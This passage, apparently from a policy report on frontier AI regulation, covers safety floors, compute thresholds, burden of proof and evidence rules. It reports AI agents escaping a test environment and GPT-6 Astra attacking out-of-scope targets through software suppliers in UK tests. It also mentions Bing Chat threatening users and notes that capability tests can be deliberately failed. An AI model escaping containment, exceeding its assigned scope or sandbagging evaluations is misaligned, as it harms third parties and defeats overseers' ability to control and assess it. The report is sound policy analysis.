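| 0.5 on the frontier developer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the frontier developer and 1 on the finished product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the application developer alone also doubles safety. But the frontier developer then contributes just enough to keep the application developer from quitting, so any unexpected cost would end the product. If the floor rose above 2, neither firm could make money and there would be no product.

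Laufer and colleagues suggest that the gain from mutual commitment may help explain why some companies ask for regulation, although a wish to shut out rivals would explain it too. In the model, the firms' payoffs peak at floors of 0.5 and 1, but these payoffs leave out external harm, so the public might want stricter floors than the firms would choose.

### What the result depends on

In this model, safety is a single number that either firm can raise and that customers will pay for. The last assumption matters most, because a rule on the application developer can displace the frontier developer's safety effort only if the frontier developer was already making some. Customers pay for accurate answers and protection of their own data. They gain little when an AI system refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, so a frontier developer that cared only about sales would provide almost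 none of that kind of safety, and a weak rule could reduce it very little. The risk that a weak rule backfires is therefore a more serious worry for ordinary product safety than for catastrophic misuse.

The effect can be larger when the application developer is bad at safety work. If each unit costs it ten times as much, the unregulated level is 0.275, and a floor of 0.165 lowers safety to the floor, a drop of 40%. The frontier developer still does some of the work, but only enough to keep its partner in business.

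Laufer and colleagues assume only one frontier developer, which makes backfiring look more likely than it would be in a competitive market. Under the floor of 0.4, an application developer would gain 0.1475 by switching to a rival frontier developer's model that came with 0.25 of safety, and the rival would spend only 0.0625 to provide it. Frontier developers would then have a reason to compete on safety, provided that their customers could judge it before buying.

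They also assume perfect compliance. Suppose the frontier developer adds nothing because it trusts the application developer to meet the floor of 0.4, while the application developer quietly adds only the 0.25 it would have chosen anyway. Safety then falls to 0.25, half of what it was with no rule.

The regulator must also know what firms would do without the rule, since a floor of 0.4 helps if products now reach 0.3 but does harm if they already reach 0.5. Setting one floor for many products makes it more likely that the floor will be below what some of them already reach. Laufer and colleagues give an example with three application developers in different fields, where a single floor lowers safety in two of the fields. Adding a floor for the frontier developer prevents this loss.

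A version of the model in which the firms also invest in performance gives similar results across nearly 50,000 simulated cases. These results come only from theory and simulation, so they show one way a rule can fail but not how often real rules do.

### The case for regulating uses

Many critics of rules for models would still put the duties on the firms that apply the models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued for this in a TIME opinion piece on SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill about the largest AI models. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng thinks it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. He argues that a model's developer cannot control what others do with it, and that the benefit or harm nearly always comes from the application.

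The comparison to a motor works well for a hiring tool or a medical device, but less well for a chatbot. Turning a motor into a bomb takes a factory, while a user may only have to type a different request to put a chatbot to harmful use.

Wang and colleagues argue in more detail that a rule based on a model's technical properties, such as its size, covers many uses but contains little that is specific to any one danger. People use the same model to screen tenants, write children's stories, draft contracts and write code, and each use has its own dangers and its own body of law. These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, which are poor guides to harm.

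Firms can also redesign a product to escape a technical definition. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted those made with recombinant DNA, a method of splicing genes. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce the same commercial traits. Wang and colleagues note that these crops may be as risky as those the law was meant to control, or riskier.

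Britain first tried to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and assigned this to existing regulators in a 2022 policy paper (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). After the release of ChatGPT, officials and researchers worried that this was not enough, and the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most advanced developers as well. It had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill for this.

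Rules for uses can also be more burdensome than they sound, because so many organisations use AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss HB 1709, a bill Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025, which would have required impact assessments wherever an AI system's decision could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan or another important service. They argue that its wording might have required a firm to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Colorado passed a similar law in 2024 and, according to aicentral's *Free to Build*, replaced it in May 2026 with narrower duties, including disclosure and a right to human review of important decisions.

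### When a rule may target the technology

Wang and colleagues accept rules aimed at a technology as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Regulating the harmful activity directly is demonstrably impractical.
- The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology's existence or design.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does.

A biased hiring tool fails the first condition, because discrimination law can already reach the employer. Sexual images of real people made without their consent come closer to meeting all three. An image generator can produce them cheaply and in bulk, and victims struggle to get them removed, so Wang and colleagues consider requiring image generators to filter them out.

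AI help with biological weapons easily meets the first condition, since a penalty after an epidemic would come too late. The second is harder to judge because the model is only one of several things that make an attack possible. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole sequence of steps that leads to the harm. The best firm to regulate may be outside the AI industry, such as a company that sells synthetic DNA and could screen its orders. Such screening protects the public whichever model the attacker used, but it fails if AI shows people how to make a weapon from materials that nobody controls.

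### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that models are a poor target for frontier rules, but conclude that the law should cover the company. Their main reason is that some dangers are not tied to any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A capable agent that lacks information about pathogens might work with a weaker model that has it. Rules on how models are used would also miss many of these dangers, and customers are unlikely to detect a flaw that arose in training.

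This year's escapes support the argument, since a rule covering customers' uses would not have applied to the companies' own tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI developers with banks and drug makers. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because what its maker does after production rarely makes it more dangerous. They supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can suddenly make a safe service risky. Frontier developers are more like banks because they keep changing their systems after release.

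Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The company would report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and would disclose major decisions between reports. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Basing coverage on spending also avoids a bad incentive. If a law applied only to developers whose models had shown a dangerous property, a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for that property.

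One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. Their reply is convincing when applied to the largest developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have a much weaker answer to another objection, which is that smaller companies may eventually build models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover those companies. They say they have no very good solution beyond making society more resilient to attack and perhaps writing separate rules for such firms.

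Rules that target models therefore keep some appeal. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, notes that training computation is fairly easy to measure and verify, though any fixed threshold goes out of date. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would rather have officials maintain an up-to-date definition based on what models can do. Lawfare reports that US executive branch officials have been considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers.

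A safety rule that binds only frontier developers does not constrain application developers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, such a rule raises safety to 0.75, compared with 1 when the rule binds both.

### The American line between building and using AI

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026, seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The draft treated firms that build AI differently from firms that deploy it. States could still have regulated how people use AI, but for three years they could not have regulated how companies build it. Under the federal rules that would have applied instead, developers of the most powerful models would have had to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they followed it, if their annual revenue exceeded $500 million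 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The draft left most firms that deploy AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

This arrangement makes Congress responsible for frontier developers and the states responsible for everyone who applies their models. But auditing a company against its own plan does not set a minimum level of safety. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says that no American law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. If that is right, the floor for frontier developers, in Laufer and colleagues' terms, is close to zero. A state that set a modest standard for medical chatbots would then be regulating only the application developer, which can backfire, and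 the draft would have stopped the state from setting a matching standard for the underlying model.

The audits would still have made backfiring less likely. A frontier developer that wanted to leave safety to its customers would have had to weaken its published plan or risk failing an audit, and the customers could have read the plan and chosen another supplier. The draft would also have required developers to disclose their risk assessments before releasing a new model. These protections work only for the dangers the plans cover, which in the draft were catastrophes such as weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks. The maker of a medical chatbot would have learned little from the plans about how often the model gives a wrong dose.

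Any distinction between building AI and using it would be hard to apply to fine-tuning. A company that trains an existing model on hospital records is both changing the model and putting it to use. If a state required safety tests for such models, the company could argue that the state was regulating AI development, and the state could answer that it was regulating medical care. Wang and colleagues expect blurred roles in the supply chain to make lawsuits over harm longer and more expensive. A statute that depends on the distinction would probably cause similar disputes over which government may set the rule.

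## Thresholds that go out of date and ways to revise them

A government that regulates frontier developers needs a test for who counts as one. Some duties have to begin during training, when nobody can yet measure how dangerous the finished model will be. Lawmakers therefore use proxies that are easier to measure and tend to accompany danger, usually the amount of computation used in training and the developer's revenue. Both become less accurate as the technology changes, and the ways of correcting them differ in speed and in whom they favour.

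### Why laws count operations

A developer can work out the computation before it rents a single chip. For a language model, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. An inspector can check the figure afterwards from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

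This kind of convenience is a legal criterion in California. Under SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test of dangerous ability doesn't meet the first criterion because the model must exist before it can be tested, and METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that outsiders may not always be able to verify the result.

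A recital of the EU AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Capabilities are themselves only a rough guide to the danger lawmakers care about, so a compute threshold is an even rougher one.

### The thresholds in force and proposed

| Law or bill | Training computation | Yearly revenue | Who can change the figures |
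|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption) | No threshold | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | The state legislature, after yearly advice |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million to be covered at all; more than $500 million for the heavier duties | Congress, after yearly advice |
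| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 | No threshold | The Energy Secretary proposes; Congress must approve |

The European threshold works differently from the American ones. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* defines a model with "systemic risk" as one with high-impact capabilities, and a model that crosses 10^25 is presumed to belong in this category. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider may contest the presumption by showing that, given its capabilities, the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Crossing the threshold therefore mainly shifts the burden of proof from the Commission to the provider.

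In California, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer whatever its revenue, and must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model. Only developers with enough revenue to count as "large" must also publish a safety framework, so a laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell would not have to. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would exempt that laboratory entirely, because it excludes any developer with $50 million or less in revenue. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has no revenue threshold, so even a university that trained a large enough model would have to submit it to the Department of Energy.

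Revenue thresholds also respond late. California and the House draft both use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and earns $2 billion in 2027 does not become "large" until January 2028. The spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would respond sooner, since a developer spends money before it earns any.

### How a fixed number decays

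Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with C₀ operations, and that better algorithms divide the computation needed for the same ability by r every year. After t years a developer needs only

C(t) = C₀ / r^t.

If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln r years. That takes 2.1 years at r = 3 and 1.3 years at r = 6. If a model needed 10^26 operations to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, then at r = 3 a developer could reach the same ability with 10^25 operations about two years later and stay outside every American threshold in the table.

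The rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. An eight-month halving time means r = 2.8, close to the threefold yearly fall assumed in the proposal for a superintelligence treaty.

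| Halving time | Fall per year (r) | Years until 10^26 becomes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.4 |

Sixfold is therefore just beyond the fast end of that interval. The figure is not absurd, though, because the data end before developers began training models to reason at length. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and the computation needed for a particular dangerous skill might fall faster or slower. A legislature can be fairly confident that its threshold will be wrong by a factor of ten within four years, but it can't be confident about when in that period this will happen.

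### Computation after training

A developer can also improve a model after training it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways to do this, such as fine-tuning and giving a model access to tools, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the gains were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could perform as if it had been trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

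SB 53 and the House draft both count the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). That closes the gap only when the later training uses a lot of computation. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much as the original run, which would bring the model in the example to only 3.03 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share of developers' computation, so counting it makes a real difference.

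Neither text counts the computation a model uses while it works on a request. A user who lets a model attempt a problem a hundred times may get results that the same model would not give in a single attempt. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, argues in *A Moving Target* that the shift toward this kind of computation had already made the EU's training thresholds confusing by 2025. He thinks regulators would have struggled to classify the newest models under SB 1047, had it passed in 2024. Lawmakers cannot easily fix this by counting that computation too, because developers cannot know in advance how much their customers will use.

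Small models made from large ones are another problem, which the Commission addresses at a lower threshold. Its guidelines treat a smaller, more efficient variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from qualified as one. Algorithmic progress weakens a rule based on a model's origin less than one based on counting operations, as long as the regulator knows the origin.

### Too many models and too few

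More developers will cross a fixed compute threshold as chips improve and investment grows. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above 10^23 operations, the Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model, and another 126 possibly above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months.

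Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this scope creep, and it leads to demands for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed the Commission to raise the European threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. But the decay calculation supports lowering it, because a threshold meant to catch a dangerous ability has to come down if that ability needs less computation every year.

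A fixed compute threshold can become too low or too high, depending on the law's purpose. Lawmakers should raise it as the largest models grow if the law is meant to cover the frontier, where unfamiliar abilities appear first, but lower it if the law is meant to address a known danger. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, a dangerous ability needs that much today, this requirement falls threefold a year, and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. After two years, a threshold that follows the frontier will be 1.6 × 10^27 operations, 144 times the 1.1 × 10^25 that the ability will then need. A threshold left at 10^26 would be nine times the requirement.

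California has chosen a threshold that moves with the frontier, and the Department of Technology's review must keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of development. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk and that additional legislation might then be necessary, but so far nobody has written it. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* likewise argues that the law's value depends on whether the state keeps updating what "frontier" means. Those updates would keep the law narrow but do nothing about an old danger that has become cheap to reproduce.

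A relative threshold would rise automatically as the largest training runs grew. Kumar and Manning looked at a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028. But a developer could not be sure before training whether the rule would cover its model, since that would depend on what its rivals were doing in private.

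For known dangers, a legislature could instead publish a schedule for lowering the threshold, for example one that starts at 10^26 operations of training compute and falls threefold a year. After two years the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability also started at 10^26 but fell sixfold a year, it would by then be only 2.8 × 10^24, so the scheduled threshold would be four times too high. A threshold left at 10^26 would be 36 times too high. Developers could plan around the schedule years ahead, but the falling threshold would cover a great many harmless models, and the law would need a simple way to exempt them.

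### Thresholds based on ability

Testing what models can do is the obvious way to exempt those that a threshold covers unnecessarily. Frontier developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies, and SB 53 requires large frontier developers to define such thresholds but lets them decide what the thresholds are.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each kind of danger. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A model reaches Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, because a stolen or escaped model could cause severe harm before any customer had access.

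Anthropic's early policy separated capability thresholds, which described what a model could do, from AI Safety Levels, which set out the security and misuse protections the company would then apply. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published roadmaps and risk reports, but kept thresholds for particular dangers. Their wording matters. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

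Leicht is sceptical of laws that would take effect once a model reaches some measured ability. He argues that a vague condition, such as the verdict of an expert panel, leaves companies unable to plan, while a precise one gives them a test they can train towards or deliberately fail. He also argues that legislators get little credit for a law that does nothing at first. His examples make him more doubtful of comprehensive rules than of modest ones, and he supports transparency duties that do not depend on any particular technique.

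### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. This standard reverses the usual burden of proof, since safeguards apply unless testers show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

The choice matters because tests are noisy. Suppose a model is dangerous if its true ability exceeds 100, and test scores vary around the true ability with a standard deviation of 10. Testers who act only when they are 95% confident that a model is dangerous will need a score above about 116. Testers who act unless they are 95% confident that it isn't dangerous will act on any score above about 84. The table shows how often each rule gives the wrong result for a harmless model with an ability of 90 and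 a dangerous one with an ability of 110.

| Rule | Score that triggers safeguards | Harmless model restricted | Dangerous model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the ability is present | 116 | 0.4% | 74% |
| Take the score at face value | 100 | 16% | 16% |
| Show that the ability is absent | 84 | 74% | 0.4% |

Better measurement reduces both kinds of error at once, which no choice of cut-off can do. With a standard deviation of 5, the strict rule would restrict the harmless model 36% of the time instead of 74% and would almost never miss the dangerous one.

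The right rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected does 20 times as much harm as adding needless safeguards to a safe one, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. "Cannot rule out" is then a sensible standard. If the ratio is only two to one, the cut-off is 33%, and the same standard would lead to far too many restrictions. The standard also needs to specify a probability, because a cautious tester can never bring the probability of danger to zero.

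Reversing the burden of proof also changes a developer's incentive to test. If safeguards are required only after danger is proven, the developer benefits from not looking for it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. Requiring safeguards whenever safety is in doubt gives the developer a reason to pay for tests good enough to remove that doubt, provided that someone checks that the tests are done honestly.

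### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the standard to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber abilities. According to Reuters, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level, as it describes in *Path to Astra*. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full abilities.

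The warning came 25 days before the designation, so a rule that required proof would have delayed the stronger controls by 25 days. Those weeks mattered because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment only a month before. The burden on OpenAI looks moderate, since customers had the model within four weeks of the warning.

Some outside evidence suggests the concern was reasonable. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assigned scope through their software suppliers, without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The test measures the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so it supports the controls more directly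 than it supports the label.

One success does not establish how often "cannot rule out" raises a false alarm. False alarms are hard to recognise afterwards, because neither a harmless model nor a dangerous one with good safeguards would lead to attacks. A training-compute threshold would not have helped in this case, since it could have shown only that Astra was a very large model.

The case also shows how much control a company has over its own capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote the levels, judged the evidence and decided that it could sell a Critical model with restrictions. In the same month, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would also revise the rules. A company can change its rules in weeks, faster than any legislature, whether to correct a bad threshold or to lower an inconvenient safeguard.

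### Letting the regulator move the line

In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. In principle this is the most accurate method, because officials can respond to new evidence without renegotiating the whole law.

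The power to revise the threshold has so far changed little. Experts and governments urged an update, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities, citing an internal note seen by MLex. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed itself. The consolidated text of 27 July kept the figure at 10^25. Leaving the number alone is the safe course for officials, because lowering it angers companies and they may be blamed for the next accident if they raise it.

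Changing thresholds makes the rules less predictable, but the problem is manageable. A developer that plans a training run for next year might find halfway through that a new threshold applies to it. The Commission could avoid most of this by announcing changes a year ahead, though the thresholds would then be somewhat less accurate. Bargaining power goes to those with regular access to the officials, which favours large firms and the governments that represent their national companies.

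California's legislators considered letting state officials update thresholds by regulation, but drew back. The vetoed SB 1047 would have had a state agency update its definition of a covered model by regulation each year, according to LegiPlex. An earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, along with an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Department of Technology now only advises. It took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

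### Requiring the legislature's approval

Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Both chambers would have to pass the resolution, and the President would have to sign it or Congress override a veto. A developer could therefore be nearly certain that the definition would not change during a training run.

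The threshold would probably not change when it should, either. If Congress took two years to revise it, the computation needed for a dangerous ability would fall by a factor of nine if it fell threefold each year, or 36 if it fell sixfold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that some risky systems might fall below the threshold for this reason, and describes the Secretary's power to propose changes as the likely remedy, but that remedy is weak if the proposal then waits in a committee.

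Requiring legislative approval gives power to anyone who prefers the existing threshold, since they only need to block the resolution in one chamber. A company whose capable model falls just below 10^26 would want no change, and so might a safety group that was more worried about the threshold rising than hopeful that it would fall. The European procedure also lets elected bodies block a change, but the new threshold takes effect if they do nothing. That default may matter more than who signs the change.

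### Rules that expire

A sunset clause makes the legislature revisit the subject. The June draft set a three-year sunset for its transparency duties, audits and limits on state laws. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold in that time, so even a punctual review would come rather late for the compute threshold. The Hawley–Blumenthal program would last seven years, and if the trend continued, the computation needed would fall more than 2,000-fold over that period.

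The duties would have applied for only two of the three years, because developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If Congress had passed the draft on the day it was published, the duties would have started by June 2027 and ended in June 2029. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have sent Congress its first advice on definitions in January 2028 and its second in January 2029, five months before the duties ended. Under another clause, the Center's own legal basis would also have lapsed after three years.

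The sunset clause makes regulation less predictable as the expiry date approaches, because a company does not know whether it will still need its audit department. It may stop investing in compliance a year early. If the renewal fails, the outdated rule expires with no more accurate federal rule to replace it.

When a rule comes up for renewal, its opponents usually have the advantage, because the rule lapses if legislators do nothing. Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, ten years after it passed. But it renewed the surveillance power known as Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, when the intelligence agencies pressed for it. Under the June draft, the limits on state laws would have expired together with the developers' duties, so companies that wanted to limit state regulation would also have had a reason to support renewing the package. Broadband Breakfast describes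 this pairing as an attempt to make the trade-off politically workable.

The text makes that bargain less secure by giving the transparency duties, the audits and the limits on states separate sunset clauses. A later Congress could extend the limits and let the duties expire. Advocates of strict rules would then depend on their own votes and on the states' wish to regain their powers. A single clause covering all three would have protected the bargain better.

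### Postponing the start

Governments can also keep a rule but delay when it takes effect. The EU did this in July 2026 with its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. According to a Council of the EU document, the duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending regulation left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

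The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. This can be a good reason. Suppose a duty prevents harm worth 6 a year and costs companies 8 a year without standards but 4 with them. The duty has a net cost of 2 a year before the standards arrive and a net benefit of 2 a year afterwards. A 16-month delay is then worthwhile only if the standards take more than eight months to arrive.

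Two features of the European delay make it more harmful than this. First, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties were due. By then, companies that had prepared on time had spent money that others saved by waiting, which gives companies a reason to wait when the next deadline approaches. Second, a transitional rule exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, with separate treatment for public authorities. A hiring tool launched in October 2027 may therefore never have to comply, and its seller would have a reason to avoid major improvements, including those that would make it safer.

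The legislators did limit the damage to predictability by choosing fixed new dates. If they had tied the law's start to the publication of standards, every delay in drafting would have postponed it, and companies that take part in the drafting could have held it up. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further extension. Companies may reasonably doubt that advice after July, but those that do will be unprepared in December 2027. Their lack of preparation would then be the strongest argument for another postponement.

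## Rules that make developers produce evidence

Thresholds, trials and risk ceilings all depend on information that frontier developers have and regulators mostly lack. A legislature can wait for that information before regulating, or pass rules designed mainly to produce it. Researchers who disagree about how much proof should precede binding limits on AI support many of the same rules for producing evidence.

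### How much proof should come first

In 2024, Stanford University researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should require strong evidence about the risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. California Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 that year.

Supporters of this position want to know AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. If an attacker succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 1.2% of the time with it, only the increase of 0.2 percentage points can justify a rule for AI. Supporters accept that the evidence on scams and biased decisions is already good but consider the evidence on biological attacks and loss of control incomplete.

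Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar for evidence favours whatever is easy to study. They also think that calls for more evidence have a bad history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which.

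The comparison with tobacco shows that an industry can use doubt to delay regulation, but not that AI is as dangerous as tobacco. By 1965 researchers had years of data on smokers and lung cancer, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Someone who asks for more evidence about AI may be stalling, or may be right that there is little.

### Where the evidence is thin

A stronger argument from Casper and colleagues is that the evidence about AI depends on what companies choose to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, which other researchers could have learned from.

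Some effects are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can easily find and remove openly hostile statements about a group, but language models trained this way still show subtler biases in how they describe people. There is no record to measure for a danger that has never occurred before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers took some comfort from them. But even if each flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row.

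The remaining biases concern the researchers, who come from a few countries and cultures. Their most influential papers address performance far more than users' rights, and many of the researchers depend on technology companies for money or jobs. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen signatories had industry affiliations that it did not list. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not refute the article's argument.

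### Limits on conduct and duties to inform

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what can go into food. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, as a nutrition label requirement does for food makers. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule helps to improve that understanding.

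They list 15 goals for such rules. Governments would set up AI institutes and require developers to register frontier models. Developers would have to document:

- what each model is for and how large it is
- their own risk assessments and those of independent assessors
- their plans for reducing risk and the effects they observe after release
- their security, their computing resources and their procedures for shutting a model down.

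Officials would see these documents in full, the public would see edited versions, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The other goals are incident reports, labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues counted nine of the 15 goals as fully adopted in the European Union and one in the United States as of February 2025.

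Both sides agree on most of this. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, though they did not specify what regulators should do about them. Supporters of a high standard of proof have since asked governments to encourage testing before release and to protect outside researchers from legal threats. The remaining disagreement is over substantive limits to address dangers that nobody has yet observed. Casper and colleagues are more willing to consider such limits.

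Companies object that documentation is a burden and leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the documents persuade lawmakers to go further, it will be because of what they contain. This answer is convincing for registration, but less so for documents that courts can use, because these create a legal risk as soon as a company writes them.

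### What the information is worth

A legislature can use the test p × e × H > C to estimate what evidence is worth. Suppose a rule has H = 500, C = 4 and e = 0.5, and p is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. If the legislature adopts the rule at once and keeps it, the expected net benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 − 4 = 1. If it first learned p from developers' reports, it would adopt the rule only at 3%, and the expected net benefit would be 0.5 × (7.5 − 4) = 1.75. The reports are therefore worth 0.75, and requiring them is worthwhile if the requirement costs less than that.

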